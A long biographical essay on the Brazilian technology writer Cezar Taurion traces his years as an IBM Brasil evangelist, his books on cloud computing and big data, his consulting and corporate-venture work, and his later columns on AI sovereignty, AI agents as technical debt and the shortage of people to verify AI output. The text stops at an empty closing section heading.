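# Cezar Taurion's career, from IBM Brasil to writing on artificial intelligence

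## Training and work as a technical evangelist at IBM Brasil

Cezar Taurion is a Brazilian information technology specialist who spent at least eight years explaining new technologies to businesses and software developers for IBM Brasil. He then moved into consulting and corporate venturing (investment by established companies in startups, or joint work with them). He now writes about artificial intelligence in the Brazilian technology press, including columns for the developer site iMasters.

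Taurion studied economics, took a master's degree in computer science and added an MBA in services marketing, according to *We have to prepare our society for the 21st century* (2015), an interview on the website of RNP, Brazil's national research and education network. *Entrevista // Cezar Taurion* (2016), published in the federal audit court's magazine, *Revista do TCU*, lists him as a teacher of an MBA course in strategic IT management at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro and a course in internet entrepreneurship at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The dates of those courses and the universities where he took his own degrees are unconfirmed. The biographical notes that his hosts print share whole phrases with the author's note in his 2009 e-book, so he probably wrote the original.

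Taurion has worked in information technology since the late 1970s, though not all of that time was at IBM. The same notes mention periods at large Brazilian and international companies without naming them. The earliest firm date for him at IBM is June 2005, when he was the company's manager of new technologies and Alexandre Barbosa interviewed him for the Brazilian *Linux Magazine*. He may have joined well before then.

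Taurion appears to have left IBM between August 2013 and June 2014. He still worked there when he gave the interview in *Quatro ondas tecnológicas fazem "tsunami" na TI*, published by Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, before the sixth Consegi, a congress on free software and electronic government. Serpro gave the date of his talk there as 14 August, without the year. Revista Espírito Livre (2009) reported on that year's congress, and FUNAG's *Amãpytuna* (2010) numbered the 2010 congress the third, so the sixth was in 2013 if the congress was held every year. In *Resenha do livro Big Data*, a review submitted in June 2014, Lawrence Koo (2014) wrote that Taurion "was" IBM's evangelist, which means he had left by then if Koo chose the tense carefully. By May 2015, Taurion was running his own firm, Litteris Consulting.

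### The evangelist's job

A technical evangelist is a company employee who explains and promotes new technology to developers, customers and the public through talks, articles and books. *Acesso e uso de arquivo digitais nas nuvens* (Eliana Bahia, 2010) gave Taurion's title at the time as manager of new applied technologies and "Technical Evangelist" for relations with independent software vendors (ISVs) and developers. ISVs write software to run on another company's platform.

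IBM needed such firms because a server is hard to sell without business software, such as an accounting package, to run on it. In the 2005 interview, Haroldo Hoffmann, who coordinated the company's work in Brazil on the free operating system Linux, told Barbosa that running Linux on a server had become commonplace and that the challenge was now to get financial and other business applications onto it. He named the Brazilian software houses Datasul and Microsiga among the partners who were helping. By the time of the Serpro interview, Taurion's title had become "IBM Chief Evangelist", in English.

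Taurion's answers to questions in 2005 give an idea of the work. He said some people still thought of Linux as kids' stuff because of its geek beginnings, but for companies it was a matter of business. He explained that offices are full of underused machines, and that grid computing finds their spare capacity and assigns it to applications that need it. He then described grids shared by several business partners, and "autonomic" systems, which manage and repair themselves without human help. He also promoted IBM, saying he was sure it was the only company that could offer this vision with the technology to support it.

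That last remark is slightly at odds with the disclaimer in *Inovação*, his e-book of August 2009, where he insisted that he spoke only for himself and never for IBM. He may well have meant it, but the 2005 interview mentions free software, grid computing and software inside consumer devices as things IBM was backing, and these are also the subjects of three of his books. IBM's catalogue probably had some influence on what he found exciting when he wrote during his time there.

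Fernando Jefferson, who wrote the foreword to that e-book, said that Taurion "simplifies any gospel and persuades crowds". Jefferson ran an IBM Brasil partner firm, so he was not a neutral source, but he was also part of the audience that Taurion's job was to serve.

Taurion did some of his persuading in informal conversations. At CIAB 2009, a banking technology event, he talked with a friend who managed IT at a mid-sized bank, and they agreed that new technology usually enters a company through individual employees, who try it at home first. Taurion recalled an older meeting at a large bank, where the IT executive asked whether any other bank used the technology on offer and politely declined on hearing that none did. The marketing executive was delighted, since his bank would be the first. Taurion advised his friend to let staff build their own applications on a cloud inside the bank before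 they rented one outside. The friend agreed to try a cloud for his development and testing team and to start an internal blog about IT projects.

### Books, blog and columns

By 2009 the Rio de Janeiro publisher Brasport had published three of his books, *Software Livre* (free software), *Grid Computing* and *Software Embarcado* (embedded software, which runs inside devices). Bahia lists these three without years. Brasport also published *Cloud Computing* in 2009 and *Big Data* in 2013. The count is slightly uncertain because Taurion wrote in August 2009 that he had published five books on the first four of these subjects, one more than Bahia names. By late 2016 the editors of Revista do TCU credited him with nine books, including works on innovation and digital transformation (rebuilding a company's products and processes around software and data). Some of the nine are presumably e-books.

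Taurion's larger output was his blog, which he started in January 2007 on developerWorks, IBM's site for programmers. According to his author's note, it was the first developerWorks blog in Latin America. By July 2009 it had more than 400 posts. He said he posted every three or four days, though the total works out closer to one post every two days. He was also writing columns for *Computerworld Brasil*, *Mundo Java*, *Linux Magazine* and *Espírito Livre*, but he valued the blog because it gave him a freedom that the columns, for editorial reasons, did not. In *Espírito Livre* he discussed the disputed question of how open-source projects earn money, and in January 2010, as Revista Espírito Livre (2010) announced, he looked back over his articles from the previous year.

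Readers soon forgot old posts, so Taurion sorted them by subject into e-books. In *Inovação*, which collects nearly forty, he repeatedly argued that invention is only one part of innovation, which runs all the way to a product that people use. Brazil's American patents fell from 336 in 2001–2003 to 304 in the next three years, while China's rose from 1,527 to 2,373. Taurion thought Brazil could not overtake the United States or Japan as an inventor and had no money to finance other countries' research, but that it could do well at turning other people's inventions into products, as it had with internet banking. To help it do so, he wanted more broadband, universities closer to business, more open trade, and an end to the Brazilian habit of "doing everything at home". He admitted that a careful analysis would need reliable data and that he had none.

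The 2009 book is about cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage over the internet instead of owning the machines. Marton and Watanabe (2012), in *Cloud computing*, a paper on the use of the technology at the University of São Paulo, quote the definition from NIST, the American standards agency. Under this definition, cloud computing differs from ordinary rental because customers draw on a shared pool of resources when they need them and can quickly take up or release capacity with hardly any dealings with the provider.

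On page 17, in a passage Bahia quotes, Taurion described this as part of a revolution under way that was deeper than the Industrial Revolution, in which wealth rests on knowledge and no longer on land, capital and labour. He also made a more modest, practical claim that the internet would become the place where people keep their files, and that they could create documents and photographs without installing software. Much of the book deals with companies and the difficulties they would have with the new model, and it covers both the potential and the restrictions of the cloud.

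The evidence of how readers received the book is favorable but limited. Bahia, who taught library science at the Federal University of Santa Catarina, recommended it to IT staff, librarians and archivists. Her two-page review is mostly description, and she raises no objections. Marton and Watanabe also cite Taurion's 2009 work, but for a passage on the internet of things (sensors and devices with a network connection), and they take their definitions of the cloud from elsewhere. Koo later called him one of the first to write about the subject. The book reached readers well outside IBM's customer base, but none of these writers tested its argument.

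### Four waves and a glass of water

In the Serpro interview, Taurion told a public-sector audience that four technological waves were already breaking: mobile devices, cloud computing, "social business" (companies' use of social networks) and big data. He said each could disrupt the industry alone, but they had to be considered together because their combined effect was a tsunami. In his view, an organisation could deny or play down the change, or it could exploit it to create new products and businesses. Presenting only two responses was effective rhetoric for a conference, but a cautious IT manager might fairly have asked about a third, such as waiting to see which wave mattered.

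Taurion explained cloud computing using the question of whether a glass is half full or half empty. He compared the glass to a physical computer, whose fixed capacity either sits partly idle or falls short of demand. With the cloud, he said, the answer is that the glass is the wrong size, because customers can always get the capacity they need.

The analogy is accurate for the customer, but it doesn't explain where the provider's capacity comes from. Marton and Watanabe explain that companies such as Google and Amazon built their systems for the busiest moment they could expect, so most of that capacity sat idle most of the time. Virtualisation, which lets one physical machine behave as several separate ones, allowed these companies to offer the idle capacity to the public as if it were constant and nearly unlimited. The provider's capacity is still fixed, but it is very large, and many customers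 use it at different times.

Big data means the collection and analysis of data too large, varied or fast for ordinary databases. Taurion defined it by four Vs:

- Volume: Twitter alone, he said, generated 12 terabytes a day.
- Variety: the data come from company systems, social media, sensors and other sources.
- Velocity: the faster a company can process information, the more decisions it can base on it.
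- Veracity: analysts should work only with data that are valid and make sense for the analysis in hand.

The last is a different kind of item from the other three because it is a standard that the data must meet, and big collections often fail to meet it. Koo reports that Taurion added a fifth item in the 2013 book, value, which the other four should produce.

He tied big data to the cloud with the slogan "big data without big servers". A company that rents computing can run a demanding analysis without owning hundreds of machines. According to Koo's summary, the book gives "cognitive computing", IBM's name for systems that learn from data, as one reason to pursue big data, because such systems learn more when they have more data. Taurion was thus writing about machine learning, as one use of big data among several, before he left IBM.

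He was less consistent on whether the excitement was justified. He told Serpro that big data was absolutely not market hype. In the book he conceded that people saw it as hype and might be right, but then compared it, as in the interview, to a tsunami still out at sea. The book is more careful, perhaps because he had less room for concessions in an interview promoting a talk.

### What became of the forecasts

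Taurion told Serpro that by around 2020 people would probably no longer speak of cloud computing, only of "computing", and that by the end of the decade big data would probably have become "just data". Both predictions rested on his forecast that doubts would fade and adoption would rise substantially over the decade. He said Brazil was behind the developed countries in adoption, and that banks and government were slower still.

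The terms "cloud" and "big data" remained in use. In an undated discussion of technology trends at the business school Fundação Dom Cabral, a speaker talked of "the world of Cloud". LETS/UnB's *Big Data no Turismo* (2022), published by a tourism laboratory at the University of Brasília, has the supposedly obsolete "big data" in its title. IBM, Taurion's former employer, kept "cloud". GRI Institute's *Marcelo Braga*, a profile of the president of IBM Brasil, credits him with running a "Software and Cloud Unit" and expanding a product named IBM Cloud. But IBM's *Fabricio Lira*, a profile of the director of the company's Brazilian data business, calls that business "Data & AI", without the "big". One likely reason "cloud" lasted better is that it names a product for sale, and sellers want buyers to know what they are paying for.

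Taurion's forecast about use was more accurate, but he gave no figure for adoption, and "substantially" is hard to get wrong. The speaker at Fundação Dom Cabral treated the cloud as established and edge computing as a newer approach that was beginning to change it by processing data in small centres near their source. The cloud did not fully replace older systems. IBM (2024) reported in slides for a talk in Portuguese that 45 of the world's 50 leading banks use mainframes, the large central computers that banks have relied on for decades. IBM sells mainframes, so it has an interest in this figure. Banks with mainframes can also rent cloud services, and the same slides show the two working together. This fits Marton and Watanabe's observation that companies seldom abandon their first investments in technology and build newer layers on top of them.

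He had made a similar prediction earlier in *Inovação*, where he wrote that within ten years it would be archaic to call the devices in people's pockets cell phones, and that talking about PCs would be like talking about fax machines. Phones did take over much of what PCs used to do, but Brazilians still call them *celulares* and offices still buy PCs.

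## Consulting, corporate venturing and the turn to AI after IBM

After leaving IBM, where he had promoted the company's products, Taurion advised companies more generally on how new technology would affect them, at first through his own firm. He was founding partner and chief executive of Litteris Consulting when RNP interviewed him on 19 May 2015, three months before he was due to speak at RNP's forum in Brasília. Litteris's clients are unconfirmed, as is whether he still runs the firm.

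By January 2017 he had two other posts. He signed *Não é o peixe grande que come o peixe pequeno* ("It is not the big fish that eats the small fish"; Taurion, 2017) as "Head & Partner of Digital Transformation & Economy" at Kick Ventures, a São Paulo firm that invests in startups, and as vice-president of innovation at the Instituto Smart City Business America. Judging by its name, the institute worked on smart cities, which use sensors and data to run services such as traffic and street lighting, a subject close to those he had covered at IBM. The byline is the only evidence for the institute post, and how long he held it is unconfirmed.

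He was still at Kick in 2019. That year, KICK Ventures gave a presentation to ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, that showed a holding company with four units. Taurion's name appeared beside the unit for digital transformation and corporate ventures, presumably because he headed it.

His next known post was vice-president for consulting and innovation at the firm CiaTécnica. *Transformação Digital*, a set of slides by Castro, Taurion and Romeira, gives him that title. The slides were for a webinar that the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton held on 2 July. They carry no year but discuss the "new normal" of the pandemic, so it was probably 2020.

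Little is documented about his career after that. Freeman's *Who is Cezar Taurion?* describes him as chief strategy officer for "major tech organizations" without naming them. Freeman works for Favikon, which sells influencer marketing, and no other source supports the title. A reported role at the institute i2a2 is also unconfirmed. The similarly named I2AI is a different body, which its *Inteligência Artificial* describes as a non-profit association that promotes the adoption of AI. The I2AI partner at the webinar was Taurion's fellow speaker, Alexandro Romeira. Revista do TCU listed Taurion's two courses in Rio in 2016, but no source confirms whether he kept teaching after that year.

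### What a corporate venture unit does

Large companies often set up a corporate venture unit because they are slow to develop anything unlike their existing business. The unit starts from something the company wants, such as a cheaper way to check insurance claims, and looks for startups working on it. It may then pay one of them to run a trial, buy a minority stake in it, or help to found a new firm. The startup gets money and a big customer in return for giving the company an early look at a technology that might otherwise reach it through a competitor. A common problem is that the startup can run out of money while the company's lawyers and purchasing department are still discussing the trial.

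Kick offered this as a service to other companies. *Kick Ventures*, a profile on the investor information site TeaserClub, describes the work as connecting the strategy of large companies with startups. Kick had begun in 2010 by co-founding businesses, and had six by about 2013. Kick says that large companies and the investment offices of rich families then approached it about investing together.

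By 2019, KICK Ventures said in a sales presentation that it had identified 22,500 startups and invested in more than 70, or about one in every 320 if the figures are right. It also said it had reached more than 25 large companies through its innovation and corporate venture programmes. This figure is the closest to Taurion's work but also the vaguest, because KICK wrote only that the programmes had "impacted" the companies, which could mean anything from a joint fund to a short workshop. TeaserClub gives the figure as 25 projects, not companies. It is unconfirmed how many of them Taurion handled.

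The work changed Taurion's audience. At IBM he had mostly addressed developers and IT managers. A corporate venture adviser needs the attention of people who can approve investments, and from 2017 on he wrote more and more for chief executives.

### Data as an asset

In the 2015 interview with RNP, Taurion explained how mobile phones and big data depend on each other. Phones gather information, and computers elsewhere analyse it. He said the value of Waze, the navigation app, comes from the number of people who feed information into it, and the value of a taxi app comes from the algorithm that finds the nearest car. Amazon's recommendations improve as the system learns more about a customer, which increases sales. Taurion didn't mention artificial intelligence, although companies now sell much of what he described under that name.

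From this he concluded that data are an asset in their own right, as important to the knowledge society as oil is to the industrial one. He gave the example of a telephone company, which knows where people are at different times of day and could sell that information to a restaurant business. Taurion called this "a sort of 'infonomics'" and predicted that companies would one day include information on their balance sheets.

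The comparison with oil conveys the importance of data but works less well for how data behave. A company can burn a barrel of oil only once, but it can sell the same records to a hundred restaurants and still have them. The records are also about people, who may object. Taurion addressed this briefly, saying that the telephone company could maintain confidentiality. That is difficult because a record of someone's movements reveals their home and workplace even with the name removed, and very few people share both. Accounting rules in most countries still keep data that a company collects in the ordinary course of business off its balance sheet.

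The interviewer also asked what this meant for universities. Taurion thought traditional teaching was falling behind students who can look anything up instantly, because it is neither interactive nor tailored to the individual. He wanted technology to adapt the course to each student, with the teacher as a "facilitator". He also wanted more use of games because, he said, mistakes are part of learning in a game but are punished in a traditional classroom. A university that understood its students better could teach each of them differently, and might earn money from what its student body knows.

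He warned that if universities didn't prepare for a more competitive world, Brazil would lose ground and remain an exporter of commodities, which he compared to playing in the second division. He had expressed the same worry in his 2009 e-book on innovation, but now he put education at the centre of it. The adaptive course was the closest he came to AI in the interview. To choose a student's next exercise, software has to estimate from past answers what the student has understood, which is a standard machine learning task.

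### Fast fish and slow fish

Taurion's article of 20 January 2017 names AI three times, each time alongside other technologies. He put it first in a list with the cloud, mobile devices, robotics, drones and several more, and said that a company would learn little from looking at any of them in isolation, because the changes would come from their combination. He had said the same at IBM of his four waves, a shorter list that did not include AI.

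The article explains why successful companies miss such changes. The first reason he gave is that early signs of a new technology are scattered and seem unconnected, and managers are too busy with daily problems to piece them together. His example is BlackBerry, whose founder and chief executive, he wrote, learned of the iPhone from a television advertisement at home. The second reason is that people expect change to be linear when technology improves exponentially. The laser sensors in Google's driverless cars cost more than $75,000 each in 2009 and about $7,500 by 2017, so the price halved roughly every two years over a little more than seven years.

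Two prices aren't enough to show that a fall is exponential, since a straight line also passes through any two points. But his practical advice doesn't depend on the fall being exponential. A company that rules out a technology because of its current price should at least check what the price was a few years ago.

Taurion then explained how software disrupts an industry. Digitalisation turns a physical product into software (dematerialisation), which makes it cheap or free (demonetisation), so far more people can use it (democratisation), and the old industry faces disruption. Smartphones replaced the camera, the voice recorder and the satellite navigation unit, and people who once paid to develop each roll of film now take thousands of pictures and post them for free. KICK Ventures listed the same five terms in the same order as part of its company culture in 2019. The American entrepreneur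 Peter Diamandis had already popularised a very similar list, so Taurion may have been applying a company doctrine borrowed from Diamandis.

His remedy was what he called the "kinetic company", which reinvents itself continually. He wrote that change happens only when the chief executive takes part, and that an IT department that keeps using slow methods becomes an obstacle. He expected AI and other technologies to lead companies to completely redesign most of their processes, and an expensive back office full of manual work to soon make no sense. He dropped the usual scale from innovators to laggards because, he argued, laggards would be forced out of the market. The title comes from a remark by Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum that in the new world the fast fish eats the slow one.

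"We have no alternatives", Taurion wrote of digital transformation, which he was then selling at Kick. The evidence is more mixed. By IBM's count, most of the world's largest banks still run mainframes, and they remain in business. One of his own examples also counts against his claim. He mentioned that Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, might start a service like Uber's with Chrysler. Waymo did open one in 2018, using Chrysler minivans, and its cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But Google had been working on the project since 2009, so Waymo got there slowly, over nine years, with the backing of a very rich parent company. Taurion also forecast that within a few years it would be hard to tell carmakers, car rental firms and insurers apart, which has not happened.

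Someone uploaded a copy of the article to the University of São Paulo's course platform, so it probably reached some students, but this doesn't show that Taurion taught there.

### "Mente Programada"

In September 2019 Taurion was writing about AI as a subject in itself, in a column called "Mente Programada" ("Programmed Mind") for the business news site NeoFeed. He is not known to have explained why he took up the subject. The order of his texts suggests that he came to it through data. His 2013 book presented learning systems as a reason to collect big data, he talked about recommendation algorithms in 2015, and he put AI first in a list of technologies in 2017. A simpler explanation fits equally well. The whole industry was talking about AI by 2019, and Taurion had always written about the industry's current topics.

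NeoFeed introduces each column with a sentence or two, possibly written by its editors, setting out the main arguments. The column of 9 September 2019 explained when to use supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people give the program examples with the right answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid", and it learns to predict the answer for new cases. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers, and the program looks for structure by itself, for instance by sorting customers into groups that buy similar things. A company with a definite question and good records of past outcomes would normally choose supervised learning.

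Two weeks later he turned to deep learning, and cited driverless cars, real-time translation and Amazon's Echo speaker as products that depended on it. Deep learning uses a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. During training, the network produces an output, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts each connection to reduce it. After millions of repetitions, the early layers respond to simple features, such as edges in a picture, and the later ones to whole objects.

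That description of the method is still correct, but a single network can now be used more widely. In 2019 a company would typically train one network to translate and another to recognise speech, and neither could do both. One large model can now do both, and can also write a program or summarise a contract, without separate training for each task.

On 21 November 2019 Taurion discussed AI's potential and limitations. According to NeoFeed, he said companies should "absolutely not" give up on AI because of the obstacles, and that understanding them would help companies adopt the technology more surely and without false expectations. He still encouraged adoption, but more cautiously than he had as an evangelist, when he told Serpro that big data was absolutely not hype.

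AI's limits have changed since 2019, when people in the field complained mostly that it needed huge sets of labelled examples and failed on anything unlike them, and that nobody could explain its decisions. The first complaint applies much less now. The second is still a serious problem, and a newer one is that language models sometimes state false things fluently and confidently.

The column also covered subjects other than AI. In January 2021, as the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived, he wrote about what NeoFeed summarised as deglobalisation and a "Bio Revolution", and about which of the pandemic's changes would last.

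### The work behind the machine

In his 2022 columns, Taurion was less excited about the technology and more interested in what goes wrong. In February he promised to show "life as it is" in artificial intelligence, and warned that it was not romantic at all. NeoFeed explained in its summary that, by some estimates, 80% of machine-learning projects never get past the prototype.

Figures like this depend heavily on what counts as failure, since a cheap prototype that shows an idea won't work has served its purpose. But the problem is real, because a prototype runs on a tidy sample of old data, while the finished system has to take in live data from the company's other software and keep working when customers or prices change and new data no longer resembles the old.

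In August Taurion returned to the subject of chief executives. Their support was essential to a machine-learning project, and he argued that a team should win it by taking them through every stage. Such a project usually begins with choosing a decision worth improving. The team then collects and cleans the data, trains a model on part of them, tests it on the rest, puts it into use and keeps checking its results. An executive who hears only about the training will underestimate the budget, because the stages before and after it often take longer. In 2017 Taurion had told chief executives that they must lead the change. Now he told technical staff how to win the executives' support, which is more useful advice because the staff can act on it immediately.

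Many companies would now skip several of these stages. They can rent a general model that someone else has trained and give it instructions in ordinary language, so a prototype may take an afternoon. They still have to connect it to their own systems and check what it produces.

Between those two columns, in June 2022, Taurion asked who teaches machines to be "intelligent" and answered that people do. Machines don't learn on their own or by their own will, and somebody must first collect, curate and label the data. This was a good correction to the way companies advertised AI, which left those workers out. A system can recognise damaged cars in photographs because people marked the damage in thousands of them.

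Taurion's August 2022 column was already incomplete as a general account of AI when he wrote it. In July 2020 NeoFeed had itself run an article on GPT-3, a language model that could write emails and poems from a few words of instruction. GPT-3 learned mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of existing text. The word that actually comes next is the right answer, so nobody has to label the text. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months after the column, and made this kind of model what most people mean by AI.

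The process still involves human labour, though. Taurion's question is still a good one, but the answer now includes the millions of people who wrote the training text without knowing they were teaching a system. Developers also pay people to write example answers and compare the system's replies, then train it further to produce the kind of reply people prefer. More recently, they have added training on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass a test.

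### Will machines replace people?

In a column on 29 April 2022, Taurion wrote about machines replacing people. According to NeoFeed's summary, he argued that we have much more to fear from humans who don't think than from intelligent machines. In his view, the machines would generate economic value through new products, services and business models, and the future would be one of humans and machines together.

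He and his colleagues had been blunter when speaking to companies. On a slide for the webinar with Castro and colleagues, he quoted a line he credited to Shoshana Zuboff's book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*: "Everything that can be automated will be automated." KICK Ventures had told its audience in 2019 that 71% of existing jobs would disappear or change by 2030. It gave no source, and the figure is close to meaningless because it counts a bookkeeper who gets new software the same as one who loses the job.

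The slide and the column are compatible if a company automates some of the many tasks that make up most jobs and keeps the person for the rest. This was a reasonable expectation in early 2022, when most AI in business classified things or made predictions and left a human to act on the result. It is less reasonable now that AI agents can work on software for hours with little supervision, because fewer tasks are left for the person and they may not add up to a job.

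The argument from economic value also leaves out who receives that value. A new business model can make a company and a country richer while the people whose work it replaced end up poorer, and "humans and machines" describes the company's position better than theirs. Thoughtless people and intelligent machines aren't really alternatives either, because a person who doesn't think can do more damage with a capable machine than without one.

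## What his 2026 columns argue about AI

Taurion now writes regularly for iMasters, a Brazilian site for software developers that has published him since 2010. The site carries the logo of Totvs, a business-software company that grew out of Microsiga and later bought Datasul. IBM had named both Microsiga and Datasul as partners in 2005. His readers at iMasters are developers, as they were at IBM, but many of the columns are about what the developers' managers should do.

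Taurion began publishing more often on iMasters in mid-2026. The site listed 229 articles by him on 12 June, 242 on 15 July and 246 on 21 July, when it published his column *Os agentes de IA podem se tornar a futura dívida técnica* (2026). He had averaged about 14 articles a year up to June, then published 17 in less than six weeks. The last five came out on consecutive working days. The 21 July column is the latest one confirmed, so it is not known whether he kept up this pace from August to December.

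The site also shows a view count, which had passed six million by then, but it can't be a count of readers. On eight columns from those weeks, it equals exactly 100 times the square of the number of articles. The author's note still lists him as chief executive of Litteris Consulting, but it is probably at least ten years old, because it lists seven books, two fewer than Revista do TCU did in 2016. It doesn't mention AI.

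### Sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and developing AI without depending on the decisions of foreign firms or governments. Taurion argued for it on 22 June 2026 in his iMasters column *Quando a IA deixa de ser tecnologia e vira infraestrutura estratégica* ("When AI stops being technology and becomes strategic infrastructure"). He started from two things he had noticed in the previous few weeks.

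Taurion wrote that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had released versions with limits on some uses, including research and development that might lead to competing systems. He accepted limits on hacking and biotechnology as normal but objected to those on research and development, because AI had made much of its progress through open publication and shared knowledge. He argued that once a supplier decides what research its customers may do, it becomes much harder to tell safety from strategic control.

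The second was that the US government was increasingly treating advanced AI as a national security matter, like other technologies whose access and export it controls. He didn't name any law or order in the column.

From these he concluded that a commercial, regulatory or geopolitical decision made elsewhere can quickly change the terms on which Brazil uses AI. A company that builds its systems on a model needs to know that the model will still be available next year under roughly the same rules, so he ranked stability as highly as performance. He added that, besides access to models, sovereignty requires advanced chips, data centres, energy, skilled people and large amounts of data, and a handful of companies and countries hold most of these.

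Anthropic's restriction supports Taurion's argument mainly by showing that a supplier can change the terms. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because few Brazilian companies were planning to build a rival to Claude, and Taurion himself wrote that Brazil doesn't need one.

Downloadable models seem to remove much of the danger, because a company can run them on its own machines and the developer can't take them back. Even if they are somewhat less capable than the best closed models, they may be good enough for most of what a bank or a ministry needs.

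Taurion had already addressed this point in June, when he wrote that even with the growth of open models, dependence remains significant as long as a small number of suppliers control the chips, the computing capacity and the other ingredients. He is clearly right about building models, but using them is different, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a chip already installed in Brazil will normally keep working after an export ban. A country with downloaded models and its own machines would fall behind gradually as the hardware aged, whereas one that rents its computing from foreign companies could lose access overnight, even if it had downloaded the models. In either case, Brazil would still depend on foreign developers to keep publishing new models.

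So the reply holds, but it makes owning computers more urgent than owning models. Brazil has had a national AI strategy, known as EBIA, since 2021. Taurion credited it with putting AI on the national agenda and giving some direction to research, innovation and governance. By his figure, the later Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) provides for about R$23 billion of investment in infrastructure, training, business innovation and national AI capabilities. "Brazil has a strategy", he wrote, and the open question is whether the country can carry it out.

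He didn't cite a missed deadline or a stalled project to support that doubt. The amount the government has spent so far would do the most to settle the question, but it is also unconfirmed. For now, his doubt is reasonable but would apply to any large public plan.

Private money may arrive faster. CGI.br's *Revista .br* (2026), the magazine of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, said on its cover that investment in data centres could make the country one of the world's hubs for training AI. That would help with only part of the problem Taurion describes, because if a foreign company owns the machines, it decides who rents them, even when they are in Brazil. The Brazilian state would gain some bargaining power, since it can tax and regulate the data centres.

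### Who decides on access

In *A corrida da IA mudou de fase* ("The AI race has changed phase"), published by iMasters on 1 July 2026, Taurion argues that governments may come to treat frontier models, the most capable at a given time, as national assets and no longer just as products. He cites export restrictions on advanced chips, the billions that governments are putting into AI infrastructure and their growing involvement in the race for frontier models.

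Taurion found it revealing that AI is often compared to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought the comparison rested on the assumption that a strategic technology need not be available to everyone on the same terms. He didn't think AI was equivalent to a nuclear weapon, but he granted that increasingly capable models carry real risks. He asked who decides who may use them, by what criteria, and who oversees decisions that mix commercial interests with security.

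These are good questions, and he left them open. They also apply to Brazil. If the country builds a national computing centre, somebody in Brasília will have to decide which universities and companies may use it, and somebody else should check those decisions.

Taurion wanted Brazil to have more research, more trained people, more computing capacity, support for local companies and applications that address Brazilian problems. He didn't think it should compete directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 2009 he had complained of the national habit of "doing everything at home", and he hasn't changed his mind. He wrote that sovereignty means reducing critical dependencies, which a country can do without making everything itself.

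He gave no costs and no order of priority, though the word "critical" suggests one is needed. A government could start by asking how long its hospitals and tax offices would keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off.

### Code that someone has to maintain

Taurion gives companies similar advice about dependence. In the 21 July column he described a meeting with the chief technology officer of a large company about how to stop AI agents from becoming technical debt. An agent is a program in which a language model answers questions and also carries out tasks, such as looking up a customer's record and issuing a refund. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in software cause later.

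Taurion wrote that almost any department can now build an agent in a few hours without going through IT. Each team picks its own model and tools, and after a while the company has hundreds of agents that depend on one another in ways few people can explain. Their behavior can also change without anyone touching the code, for example when the supplier updates the model.

His remedy is a common platform for all of a company's agents, with shared rules on identity, memory and access to models, and constant monitoring of cost and quality. He also wants companies to treat the model as replaceable. If a company writes its business rules into instructions that work well with only one supplier's model, it will struggle to switch suppliers.

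The remedy resembles the internal cloud for staff-built applications that he recommended to a bank manager in 2009. He was mainly trying to get the bank to allow experiments then, but now that they happen anyway, he wants somebody to oversee them. His evidence is the meeting and his long experience of earlier waves of software. He gives no count of agents that companies have had to abandon, so his forecast is plausible but hard to measure.

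He had raised the same worry about ordinary code on 12 June, in iMasters' *A IA está acelerando o desenvolvimento ou a dívida técnica?* (2026), where he warned of technical debt on an industrial scale. He argued that AI-written code often looks right. It runs, passes its tests and solves the immediate problem, but it may also add complexity that somebody will have to understand later. In his view, the AI doesn't account for that later work, and people will be the ones called at three in the morning when the system fails.

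Taurion left out that AI, by making new code easier to write, also makes old code easier to replace. Old code that nobody dares to touch is a common form of technical debt, so AI can reduce that debt as well as add to it. But somebody still has to review the replacement, and Taurion also argued that people's capacity to review code hasn't kept up with the capacity to produce it. He ended by asking whether the new code would still make sense in five years, which nobody can know yet.

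### Who checks the work

A week later, in *A próxima crise da IA pode ser a falta de verificadores* (iMasters, 2026), Taurion extended this point from code to everything AI produces. He argued that work has become cheap to produce but is still slow and expensive to check, because checking depends on experienced people and there are too few of them. He also argued that companies will be tempted to deploy systems before checking them properly.

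He thought the obvious solution, having AI check AI, could be dangerous. If two systems share the same biases and assumptions, one may approve the other's mistakes, and the company will feel safe when it isn't. He offered no figures, but the argument about shared mistakes is reasonable, and it also applies to close colleagues who check each other's work.

It goes less far than he thought, at least for software. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof breaks the argument into small logical steps, and a conventional program, not a language model, checks each one. The program doesn't rely on Claude's assumptions, so it rejects the proof if Claude makes a mistake. Verification used to be so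 slow that experts needed 20 person-years for a single kernel, the core of an operating system.

A proof shows only that the code has the property somebody wrote down, so a person still has to choose the right property. Much office work has no such property to prove, because nobody can write a formal definition of a fair performance review or a good marketing plan. The shortage Taurion describes is therefore likely to ease first in software and mathematics and to last longer where people disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

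His more original point was that the experts needed to check AI's work learn by doing junior work, which companies are automating. "We are removing the lower rungs of the ladder", he wrote, and then wondering why there aren't enough qualified people at the top. Deweik (2026), in *O trabalho partido em dois*, a column for the magazine *Veja São Paulo*, drew a similar picture from a billion job advertisements, with pay rising sharply for some workers and a generation left without a way into the job market. Job advertisements can show that entry-level openings are disappearing, but they can't show by themselves that AI is the cause.

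No single company has much reason to fix this, because training a junior costs money now and the junior may leave for a competitor after becoming an expert. Taurion didn't propose a solution, though apprenticeships and teaching hospitals exist to solve a similar problem.

### Jobs

Taurion stated his view of jobs in the title of his 16 June column, "AI is not eliminating professions. It is transforming work." What evidence he gave for it is unconfirmed. The title fits his 2022 prediction of a future of humans and machines together, but it is slightly at odds with his column on verifiers, published three days later, because a profession that stops taking beginners will eventually run out of members.

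The title can also be true even if many workers become worse off. Deweik described a split between people whose pay is soaring and others who cannot enter the field. That split would transform work without eliminating any profession.

### Slow companies and fast promises

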